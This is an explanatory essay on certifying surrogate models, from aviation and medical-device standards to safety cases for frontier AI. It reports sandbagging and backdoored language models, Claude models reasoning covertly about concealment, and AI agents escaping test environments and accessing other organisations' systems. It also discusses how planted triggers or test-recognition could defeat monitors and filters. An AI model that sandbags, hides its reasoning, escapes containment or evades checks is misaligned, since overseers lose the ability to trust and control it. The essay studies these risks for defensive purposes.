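An operator can remove a backdoor without finding it. In 2025 Goldwasser and other colleagues published work on this approach, which Kaneko calls oblivious defence. The sandbagging game gave a practical example, in which fine-tuning a model on a single correct example from the test restored full performance in every case. The same training also improved the harmless models, so the blue team could not reliably tell which models had been sandbagging.

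Removal has limits too. The AI Security Institute notes that this kind of fine-tuning needs examples of perfect performance, which are hard to produce for open-ended tasks. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that their query-proof backdoors can survive further training by gradient descent. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a backdoor, but only if the operator knows how large the attacker's alterations can be. Checking that the supplier trained the model as agreed would prevent some attacks if the check also covers the random numbers used in training. Such checks make training more expensive and don't help a client who lets the supplier decide how to train the model.

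In a paper from October 2026, Kaneko argues that cryptography can't protect the most common kind of backdoor in language models. To install one, the attacker adds training examples labelled using a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers. The model has to learn this rule from the examples well enough to apply it to new inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too, so a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install this way.

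Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's model applied it to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 positions using secret weights, both sides stayed at about 50% accuracy, which is chance. The attacker's models had partly memorised their training examples but had not learned a rule that worked on new ones.

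This argument does not cover the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, because there the attacker changes the model directly or tampers with the randomness of training. An inspector who controls the whole training process and worries only about poisoned data can therefore ignore them.

But Kaneko's proof assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggers, and the inspectors don't have any. It covers recovering the rule from those examples, not discovering that a backdoor exists. In a further experiment, Kaneko obtained examples by searching a backdoored model for inputs that made its known malicious reply more likely. This worked well when the trigger was a combination of up to eight strings, but mostly failed at ten. The inspectors could try the same search with the administrator's password as the target, since they know what that leak would look like. They could not use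 it to look for a harmful answer they hadn't thought of.

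## How do engineers certify the use of simplified models?

Engineers had to decide when to trust simplified models long before language models existed. They approve implants and aircraft partly on evidence from simulations that leave out much of the physics, and they have written standards for deciding when that evidence is good enough.

These standards distinguish verification, which establishes that a program solves its equations correctly, from validation, which establishes that those equations are right for the purpose. Verification here includes ordinary software tests and estimates of numerical error as well as formal proofs. Validation requires something to compare the model with, usually measurements. The inspectors use f in place of measurements, so comparing g with f on test prompts is a form of validation.

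A model's *validation domain* is the range of conditions in which people have checked it against its reference, but they often want to use it outside that range. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. Modellers might fit it to the present speed of the ice surface, validate it against the past decade's movement of the line where the glacier starts to float, and then use it to predict the glacier's ice loss by 2100. At each step, the model has to get more processes right and there is less data to check it with.

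### Evidence that grows with the stakes

In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for computer models of medical devices. As Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues explain in *In silico trials* (2021), a manufacturer first states the question the model will help answer. The manufacturer then describes the *context of use*, the model's exact role in answering that question alongside any other evidence.

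Engineers next assess the model risk, which has two components. *Model influence* is how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence, and *decision consequence* is how bad a wrong decision would be. The checks should be more rigorous when the model risk is higher.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted this approach in guidance issued in November 2023. According to the FDA's webinar on the guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), the question "Is the device safe?" is too broad, and a better one is whether an implant resists fatigue fracture under the worst load its makers expect. To validate the model, the makers might test one implant, several, or enough for a statistical conclusion, depending on the risk. Neither the standard nor the guidance turns the evidence into a numerical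 credibility score, so manufacturers have to argue that it is sufficient. When asked whether a device in the highest risk class could win approval on simulations alone, an FDA reviewer answered that it could in theory but would be quite challenging in practice.

Park and Lee (2026), in *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, applied V&V 40 to two uses of a model of a titanium plate that holds broken ribs together. In the first, simulation would be the only evidence that adding screw holes does not weaken the plate. The model had to agree with bending tests to within 5%, and the comparison had to account for uncertainty in both the model and the measurements. In the second, simulation would supplement physical tests of pre-bent plates, and agreement within 10% was enough. The largest error on the pre-bent plates was about 7%, which was acceptable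 for this use but would have been too large for the first.

For the first use, the model predicted that plates with 10 or 12 holes would perform within 0.2% of the tested 8-hole plate, but Park and Lee did not bend any of those plates. They say a regulator would need such tests before accepting the simulation as the only evidence, so even this careful study did not fully justify the riskier use.

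They validated the basic model on four flat plates under one type of load, which would be a tiny test set for a neural network. Engineers can accept so few tests because the mechanics of titanium are well understood. If a plate bends normally under 50 newtons and under 60, nobody expects it to snap at 55. The inspectors know of no comparable laws for f, which can behave normally on two prompts and leak a password on a third that differs from them by one word.

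The FDA's 2023 guidance doesn't cover stand-alone machine-learning models. In January 2025 the agency published separate draft guidance for AI models used in developing drugs. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry* (2025) describes the draft's seven-step procedure, in which the evidence needed again depends on context of use and model risk.

### Outside the validated range

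In 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry because a piece of foam had damaged its wing at launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a model called Crater. Within its validated range, Crater overstated damage, but this piece of foam was about 400 times larger than anything in that range. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the heat-resistant tiles, and the engineers discounted the prediction partly because they knew the model was conservative. But nobody knew how accurate Crater was for such a large object, or whether it would still overstate the damage.

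NASA (2024) says that it considered findings from the Columbia investigation in developing its standard for models and simulations. One aim of an earlier version was to make it clear to decision-makers whenever a model was used outside its limits. V&V 40 similarly requires a manufacturer to show that the validation tests are relevant to the context of use, and to run new tests to extend the model to new conditions.

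Good agreement within the tested range isn't enough to justify using a simplified model outside it. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (2014) argues that engineers also need to know how the model works and where its parts stop being valid. With that knowledge, they can sometimes estimate the error outside the range. *Physics-Guided Spectral Parametric Reduced-Order Modeling for Transient Prediction of Controlled Dynamical Systems* (2026) found that errors generally grow with distance from the sampled conditions. It suggests testing a few points outside the range and fitting a curve to the errors there, but warns that predictions are credible only while the same physical behaviour persists. A trigger planted in a neural network would defeat this method, because the simplified model's error can be zero on every prompt without the trigger and jump to its maximum when the trigger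 appears.

Even a wide validation domain can cover only a small fraction of the possible combinations of conditions. If tests cover 90% of the range of each of five independent parameters, they cover at most 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the combinations. With 50 parameters, they cover at most 0.5%. Engineers therefore try to describe a system with as few parameters as possible.

### A bound that needs no full solution

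For some simplified models, engineers can calculate a limit on the error without knowing the right answer. Many problems in structures and heat flow reduce to a large set of linear equations,

$$A u = b ,$$

where b contains the loads, A describes the structure and u is the unknown response, perhaps a million numbers. A *reduced-order model* approximates u by a weighted sum of, say, 20 solutions that engineers have already computed for other loads. It then has to find only 20 weights. Call the result û.

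Putting û back into the equations shows how far it is from satisfying them. The difference is the residual, r = b − Aû. Since b = Au,

$$A(u - \hat u) = r .$$

Suppose that A shrinks no vector by more than a known factor, so that ‖Av‖ ≥ β‖v‖ for every v, with β above zero. Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, and β is the *stability constant*. It follows that

$$\|u - \hat u\| \;\le\; \frac{\|r\|}{\beta} .$$

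Engineers can calculate the right-hand side without u. With a residual of 0.01 and a stability constant of 2, the error is at most 0.005. If one entry of û is a load, and the reduced model predicts 0.95 for it, the full model's load is at most 0.955, which is below a limit of 1.

This bound involves no test samples or probabilities. If the reduced model leaves out something important, the omission shows up in the residual. The stability constant β can be hard to calculate, but engineers can often find a value that is valid for a range of conditions and reuse it. Near a resonance, where a small force causes a large response, β can be close to zero. With β = 0.0001, the same residual would give an error limit of 100, which is too large to be useful.

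The bound covers only the difference between the reduced model and the full equations, so it is a form of verification. If the real load can be 5% higher than the full equations predict, it could reach about 1.003, which is above the limit. Engineers still need validation to rule that out.

### Braking distance

Some aircraft have systems that estimate braking distance to warn pilots when they are about to run off the end of the runway. The physics models that authorities have approved for this estimate can be too computationally demanding for an on-board computer. *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) describes work at Airbus on replacing such a model with a small neural network. Underestimating the distance could lead a pilot to land on a runway that is too short, which is worse than the unnecessary warning an overestimate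 may cause.

Ducoffe and her colleagues trained a network on 544,000 outputs of the physics model. It was accurate, with a mean squared error of 5.3, but it understated the distance in about 55% of cases. They then compared the network with the physics model on another 181,000 cases, found the largest understatement, and added that amount to every prediction. Because they chose this shift after looking at the data, they used a version of the Bernstein bound that holds for all possible shifts at once. With 99.9999999% confidence, the shifted network understates the distance in at most 0.04% of cases.

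If the engineers had fixed the network and its shift in advance and seen no failures in 181,000 cases, the limit at the same confidence would have been about 0.011%. Allowing the shift to be chosen afterwards and using the looser formula together made the limit about 3.5 times as high.

The shift made the network much less accurate, raising its mean squared error to between 94 and 142, depending on the training method. *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* introduces a training loss that accounts for the later shift, and this loss gave the lowest error.

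A confidence of 99.9999999% leaves a one in a billion chance that the bound is wrong. *Safety of NN Controlled Systems* (Claviere, 2020) gives an example of an aviation safety requirement that applies the same number to failures instead: a catastrophic failure must have a probability below one in a billion per hour of flight. The braking bound allows up to four understatements in 10,000 cases. Most of those would probably be harmless, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Showing by sampling, with the same confidence, that understatements occur in at most one case in a billion would take about 21 billion comparisons.

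The 0.04% also depends on how the test cases are distributed. If engineers draw them evenly from a wide range of speeds and weights, all the understatements could fall in a small part of that range where one airline's aircraft often land.

A proof for every input is possible if the braking distance never falls as any input rises. Gauffriau and colleagues divide the inputs into boxes. In each box, let a be the corner where every input is lowest and c the corner where every input is highest. They train a network g that never decreases either, which they ensure by allowing no negative weights, and that satisfies g(a) ≥ f(c) in every box. For any x in the box,

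$$g(x) \;\ge\; g(a) \;\ge\; f(c) \;\ge\; f(x),$$

so the network never understates the distance. On an industrial data set, Ducoffe reports a root-mean-square error of 445.7 for this network, compared with 3.3 for an ordinary one. Smaller boxes would allow a tighter network, but in the worst case, halving their width with ten inputs multiplies their number by 1,024.

### Collision avoidance with a fallback

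The ACAS Xu networks replace a very large table. For each point on a grid of positions, headings and speeds, the table contains a score for every manoeuvre the system can recommend. The networks use far less memory, but they don't reproduce the table exactly.

Engineers can check such a network against the table one box at a time. They divide the possible inputs into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points, and record which manoeuvres the table recommends at the corners of each box. Verification software then tries to prove that, everywhere in the box, the network recommends one of those manoeuvres. In flight, the aircraft uses the network in boxes where the proof succeeded and the table in the rest:

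$$\text{advice}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{network}(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is in a verified box,} \\ \text{table}(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The combined system then agrees with the table, in this sense, on every input the boxes cover. A poor network makes the system larger but no less safe, because the proof fails for more boxes and more of the table has to stay on board. Finding the right box takes a few numerical comparisons.

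Ducoffe gives figures for a related property, the stability of the network's advice throughout a box. For the best of three sets of networks, a fast but inexact verifier proved stability in 84% of 304,000 boxes in eight minutes, while an exact method took nine hours. If agreement with the table were equally easy to prove, the aircraft would have to keep the table entries for about 48,000 boxes. The exact method might reduce that number, since the fast one can fail to prove the property in a box where it holds.

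Checking that the network agrees with the table does not show that the table is safe. The check also covers only one recommendation at a time, but an encounter between aircraft involves a series of them, and small early differences can lead the aircraft to different positions. Claviere therefore analyses the network together with the motion of the aircraft it controls.

### Flammable fuel tanks

Aircraft manufacturers must show that the vapour in fuel tanks is rarely flammable, which they do by simulating more than 10,000 flights. In *Towards Trustworthy Surrogate Models for Augmenting Certification*, Heidari, Werthen-Brabants and colleagues trained networks to imitate these simulations, using 12,000 flights with temperatures and oxygen levels for each minute. A minute counts as flammable if a tank's temperature is in a dangerous range and its oxygen level is too high.

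They compared an earlier general-purpose network, a pair of networks focused on the relevant outputs, and an ensemble that averages many such networks. The last two columns of the table follow from their precision and recall figures.

| Surrogate | Minutes classified correctly | Flammable minutes missed | Error in total flammable time |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 99.918% | 6.3% | −0.3% |
| Focused | 99.961% | 1.6% | +2.7% |
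| Ensemble | 99.973% | 1.4% | +1.1% |

Heidari and colleagues say accuracy is not a sufficient measure here because flammable minutes are rare. Their figures imply that about one minute in 150 is flammable, so a model that never predicted a flammable minute would be right about 99.3% of the time.

The last column reverses part of the ranking. The general network misses more flammable minutes than any other model but gets the total almost exactly right, because its false alarms nearly cancel its misses. The rule concerns average flammability across a whole fleet, so the total may matter more for certification than the classification of each minute. The same network would be the worst choice for warning a crew during a particular flight. V&V 40 starts with the context of use because a model's suitability depends on it.

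The researchers can make any of the surrogates more cautious by widening the dangerous temperature range and lowering the oxygen limit, which leads to fewer missed minutes but more false alarms. They also tested whether they could use a surrogate to detect flights outside its validation domain. They trained an ensemble without maintenance flights, which start with unusual oxygen levels, and found that its members disagreed more on those flights than on ordinary ones, though they report that the ensemble was occasionally overconfident.

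### Guidance for machine learning in aircraft

Heidari and colleagues describe the rules for machine learning in aircraft as still emerging. In 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a roadmap for AI and a concept paper on systems that assist people or work alongside them. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have a joint committee on AI.

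In *Robustness Verification*, Ducoffe (2024) links the demand for robust networks to ARP6983, a document from this joint committee. She also names ForMuLA, a project in which EASA and the aerospace company Collins studied how formal methods could support the approval of machine learning. One of the project's concerns is the "absence of unintended functionality", which is close to what the inspectors want to establish about f.

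Formal methods are much closer to covering small surrogates than to covering language models. In her 2022 talk, Ducoffe said that industrial surrogates have about 50,000 parameters, while networks for language have more than 86 million. She also warned that a property proved for a network may no longer hold once engineers convert the network to run on an aircraft's computer.

### What carries over to large networks

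The inspectors can adopt the idea of context of use immediately. They already have a precise question, whether f ever reveals the administrator's password, but they still have to state how much of the answer depends on g. Model influence is highest if a clean inspection of g is their only evidence, and lower if a separate filter also blocks the password.

The inspectors also have an advantage over many engineers. A full simulation of a structure may take days, which is why a residual bound is so valuable, but the language model f answers in seconds. The inspectors can therefore measure the exact difference between f and g on any prompt, and they need g only for the prompts that nobody has run.

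Engineers can cover the inputs they haven't tested by testing a grid, as in the earlier example, if there is a known limit on how steeply f and g can change. In a presentation on bounding a surrogate's largest error, Novello uses networks with a known limit of this kind, called a Lipschitz constant. The number of tests grows quickly with the number of input variables. Suppose again that the error can change by at most 10 per unit of distance. Each variable lies between 0 and 1, and distance means the largest difference in any one variable. To find the largest error to within 0.1, engineers have to test 50 values of each variable. That takes 2,500 tests with two variables, about 312 million with five and about 10³⁴ with 20. A prompt of 1,000 tokens would require far more, and there may be no useful limit on how much changing one token can alter f's answer.

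The residual bound has a similar problem because the layers of f can amplify a surrogate's errors. A surrogate that imitates f layer by layer has a residual at each layer, which is the error it makes there given its own earlier values. In the earlier example of 20 layers that can each double a difference, residuals of 0.001 per layer could add up to an error of about 1,049, which corresponds to a stability constant of roughly one millionth. Engineers can often show from a structure's physics that it is stable, but training doesn't normally give a language model any such guarantee.

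Finally, an aircraft can detect when it has left its validation domain by comparing a few numbers with their limits, and then switch to the table. An operator could likewise have f refuse a suspicious prompt or pass it to a person, but would first have to recognise the prompt as suspicious. Disagreement within an ensemble might expose an odd-looking prompt, as it exposed the maintenance flights, but probably not an ordinary prompt containing a short cue. Surrogates trained without the cue could all give the same harmless answer while f leaks the password.

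An operator can recreate the engineers' situation by replacing free text with a form. If the form has four fields with 50 options each, there are 6.25 million possible prompts. With random sampling switched off, f could answer all of them in about 17 hours at 100 prompts a second, and the operator could check every answer for the password without using a surrogate.

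## How would a surrogate enter a safety case?

Operators who can't check every answer have to argue from partial evidence. In many safety-critical industries, they make this argument in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case has a claim about the system, evidence such as proofs and test results, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

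The context limits all three. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that engineers first decide what belongs to the system and what belongs to its environment, then state the conditions in which they claim the system is safe, much as the inspectors have to state C and 𝒟. Long adds that safety cases usually cover harm from intended use and leave out adversarial use. A safety case for the text model f would have to cover adversarial use, because the person most likely to type the trigger is someone who knows it.

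### A short example

Suppose a hospital wants a network f to set the flow rate of an infusion pump from a patient's recent readings. More than 1.0 millilitres per minute is dangerous. The network is too large for a verifier, so engineers distil it into a small network g and verify that instead. Their safety case could look like this:

| Part | Statement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | On this ward, f sets a dangerous rate for at most one set of readings in 10,000 | Follows if all four premises are true |
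| Premise 1 | g never sets a rate above 0.7 for any readings in the permitted ranges | Proved by a verifier |
| Premise 2 | f and g differ by more than 0.2 on at most one set of readings in 10,000 | Estimated with 99% confidence, from 46,050 fresh sets with no such difference |
| Premise 3 | Readings on the ward stay in the permitted ranges and follow the same distribution as the test readings | Assumed, though software can enforce the ranges |
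| Premise 4 | Rates up to 1.0 are safe for these patients, and the pump runs the version of f that was tested | Assumed, on the advice of doctors and the supplier |

The argument is the earlier margin calculation, in which f sets a rate of at most 0.9 wherever f and g differ by at most 0.2. Only the first premise is proved for every input, so the claim must allow exceptions. If the pump takes a reading every minute, it makes 1,440 decisions a day, and one dangerous rate in 10,000 decisions is about one a week. The hospital would probably reject this claim even if it were certain to be true.

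### How doubts add

The 99% confidence in premise 2 leaves a doubt of 1%. Suppose the engineers also judge that there is a 0.1% chance that premise 3 is false, and treat the other two premises as certain for now. The argument needs every premise, so

$$\Pr[\text{at least one premise is false}] \;\le\; 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011 .$$

The union bound therefore guarantees at most 98.9% confidence in the conclusion, however exact the proof about g. The bound holds whether or not the doubts are related. Assuming they are independent raises this only to 98.901% (0.99 × 0.999).

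The other two premises are also uncertain. If there is a 0.5% chance that a bug in the verifier produced a false proof, and a 2% chance that the doctors' limit is wrong, the guarantee falls to 96.4%. For a case with 20 premises, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, the guarantee is only 80%.

The total doubt in a safety case can't fall below its largest single doubt, however good the other evidence is. The statistical limit for the braking-distance network has a one in a billion chance of being wrong. If there were also a 0.1% chance that the test cases misrepresented real landings, the total doubt would be about 0.1%, and a billion more simulated landings would not reduce it. The total would also be no more objective than the judgement behind the 0.1%, even though the one in a billion comes from a theorem.

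If a premise is false, f may still be safe, but this argument no longer shows that it is. The 98.9% is therefore the confidence that the argument can guarantee, not the probability that the pump is safe.

### What published sketches require

A safety case sketch sets out the argument that a developer could make if the missing evidence existed. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, wrote one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Two copies of the model debate each question during training, and the training rewards a copy for winning. The sketch needs four claims:

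1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. Debaters who play that well make mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a limit ε.
4. The system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome at an error rate of ε.

The fourth claim makes an average error rate sufficient for safety. Buhl and colleagues require what they call a low-stakes context, in which a few decisions can do only a little damage. If ρ is the most that one decision can cost and k is the number of decisions before retraining can correct the model, ρk must be small compared with everything at stake. If ρ is $100 and k is 500, ρk is $50,000. In the running example, one leaked password costs $10 million, so the inspectors would have to limit what the password gives access to before they could make this argument.

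Supporting the first claim may require looking inside the model. A model could avoid trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them, and Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that ruling this out will take new techniques that use the model's internals. They don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument from the sketch.

A more direct proposal is to inspect the whole model before deployment. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the hope, called enumerative safety, that interpretability would justify the claim that a model stays safe even on unfamiliar inputs. It may be enough to reliably detect concepts related to deception, without working out every algorithm. But a capable chat model probably has many concepts for how its answers affect what users believe, so finding one would not show that the model deceives anyone. According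 to the paper, a safety case based on understanding requires high confidence, and interpretability is "very far" from providing it.

Two earlier papers reached similar conclusions. *Safety Cases* (2024) judged that interpretability methods were not fine-grained enough to justify safety conservatively. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposed that regulators could ask developers to show that their tools reliably tell deceptive models from honest ones. It also found no case in which mechanistic interpretability had yet meaningfully strengthened a safety argument. Auditing games have since begun to test whether tools can do this, but the success rates are too low to meet the proposed requirement.

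### What developers report

Developers now use internal inspection mainly to find problems. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that, by analyzing activations, it had detected earlier versions of its model Claude Mythos Preview reasoning about concealment and manipulation when none of this appeared in their written reasoning. An auditor who read only the written reasoning would have missed it. But the finding doesn't establish how often the same analysis would miss such reasoning.

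OpenAI uses probes on its models' activations as the first layer of its monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, reviewer models then read the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can go through the full transcript. OpenAI replayed an incident from July 2026 in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. OpenAI built this system after the incident, so the replay is an easier test than a new kind of attack would be. The replay also tested all the layers together, so it does not provide a detection rate for the probes.

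Claims that a danger is absent rest on broader arguments. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* makes eight claims about misalignment. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This matters to the other claims because a clean record is good evidence only if the models could not easily misbehave unnoticed. The third claim is that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, a review of how it trained these models, and an assessment of the models themselves.

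The report separately addresses misalignment that appears only in some contexts, which is closer to a planted trigger. Anthropic claims that the expected harm from this kind of misalignment is low. It acknowledges that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that the models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Anthropic has already had to weaken its overall conclusion about the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated that risk as low, up from very low, because disclosures about incidents in cybersecurity tests had increased the company's uncertainty. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at low three weeks later. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the same rating for a later model but calls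 such assessments "a function of vibes". He reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR, which evaluates AI models, also agreed that the risk is low but questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk report.

The incidents show how a claim of absence can fail. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The automated search used to collect the transcripts had missed some, and when Anthropic found and scanned these in August, it discovered a fourth case, from January. Even if the first scan made no errors on the transcripts it covered, the claim that there were only three cases also depended on it having covered every relevant transcript.

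Google DeepMind has instead made a "scheming inability" safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) cites an outside review of that case. An inability argument holds that a model can't do the harmful thing, so it can rely on tests of ability without showing that the model wouldn't try to do it.

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea to training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for successful actions. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match because new behaviour emerges at each level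 of capability. The guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they do not cover deployment. One guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because training against that reasoning could teach the model to hide what monitors look for.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depends heavily on restricting what the models can reach. That month it also brought in four outside assessors, including the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire's work will also be a search for problems, because it will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models mainly to monitor and debug training runs,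 according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

### Can several weak arguments make a strong one?

Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers may be able to write a decent safety case by combining independent arguments, even if each has flaws. OpenAI similarly defends its layers of protection by arguing that if one fails, others may prevent the harm or raise an alarm. This approach is reasonable because no single method comes close to ruling out a hidden danger, and even an imperfect check helps if it catches something the others miss.

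As with repeated searches, additional checks help more when they miss different dangers. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, and four checks come back clean. Each clean result is three times as likely if the model is sound as if it is misaligned. The probability of misalignment falls to about 0.3% if the checks are independent, but only to 7.7% if all four in effect repeat the same observation. Whether Anthropic's four supporting arguments justify "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are.

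In the pump's safety case, independence made almost no difference, because the argument needed every premise. Here one successful check is enough to reveal the danger, so the conclusion depends on how often all of them fail together. Let s be the share of dangers that every check misses, and suppose that each of k checks independently misses a share m of the rest. The share that gets past all of them is

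$$s + (1-s)\,m^k .$$

Suppose four checks each independently miss 30% of the problems outside any shared blind spot. Together they miss 0.8% of all problems if there is no shared blind spot, and 5.8% if 5% of problems fall in one (s = 5%). In the second case, adding more checks of the same kinds cannot bring the combined miss rate below 5%.

There is good reason to expect different kinds of evidence to share blind spots. A model that recognises tests could behave well in all of them, and its activations during those tests might look normal too. A planted trigger causes the same problem even if the model can't recognise tests, because behavioural tests, a distilled student and a sparse replacement model can all be built from prompts that lack the trigger.

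Some arguments also depend on each other directly. Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's outside assessors, will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If that reasoning would not be detectable, the lack of visible attempts is much weaker evidence for the third claim.

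In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of remaining risks, presumably because people can list only the risks they have thought of.

Researchers could measure part of the overlap by planting dangers and counting those that every method misses. If they planted about 300 randomly drawn dangers and at least one method caught each of them, they could say with 95% confidence that the share missed by every method is below 1% for dangers of that kind. Even if at least one method had found each of AuditBench's 14 behaviours, and those behaviours were a random sample, that share could still be as high as 19%. Until somebody runs such a test on a larger scale, developers have little basis for multiplying the miss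 rates of several inspections.

The case for combining evidence is stronger when the safeguards work by different means. A filter that blocks the administrator's password can stop a leak even if no one knows the trigger, so it can catch leaks that a surrogate fitted to ordinary prompts would miss. For accidental leaks, it may be fair to treat failures of the filter and the surrogate as nearly independent. But an attacker who plants a trigger that the surrogate omits can also train f to spell the password backwards, and then both safeguards fail on the same prompt.
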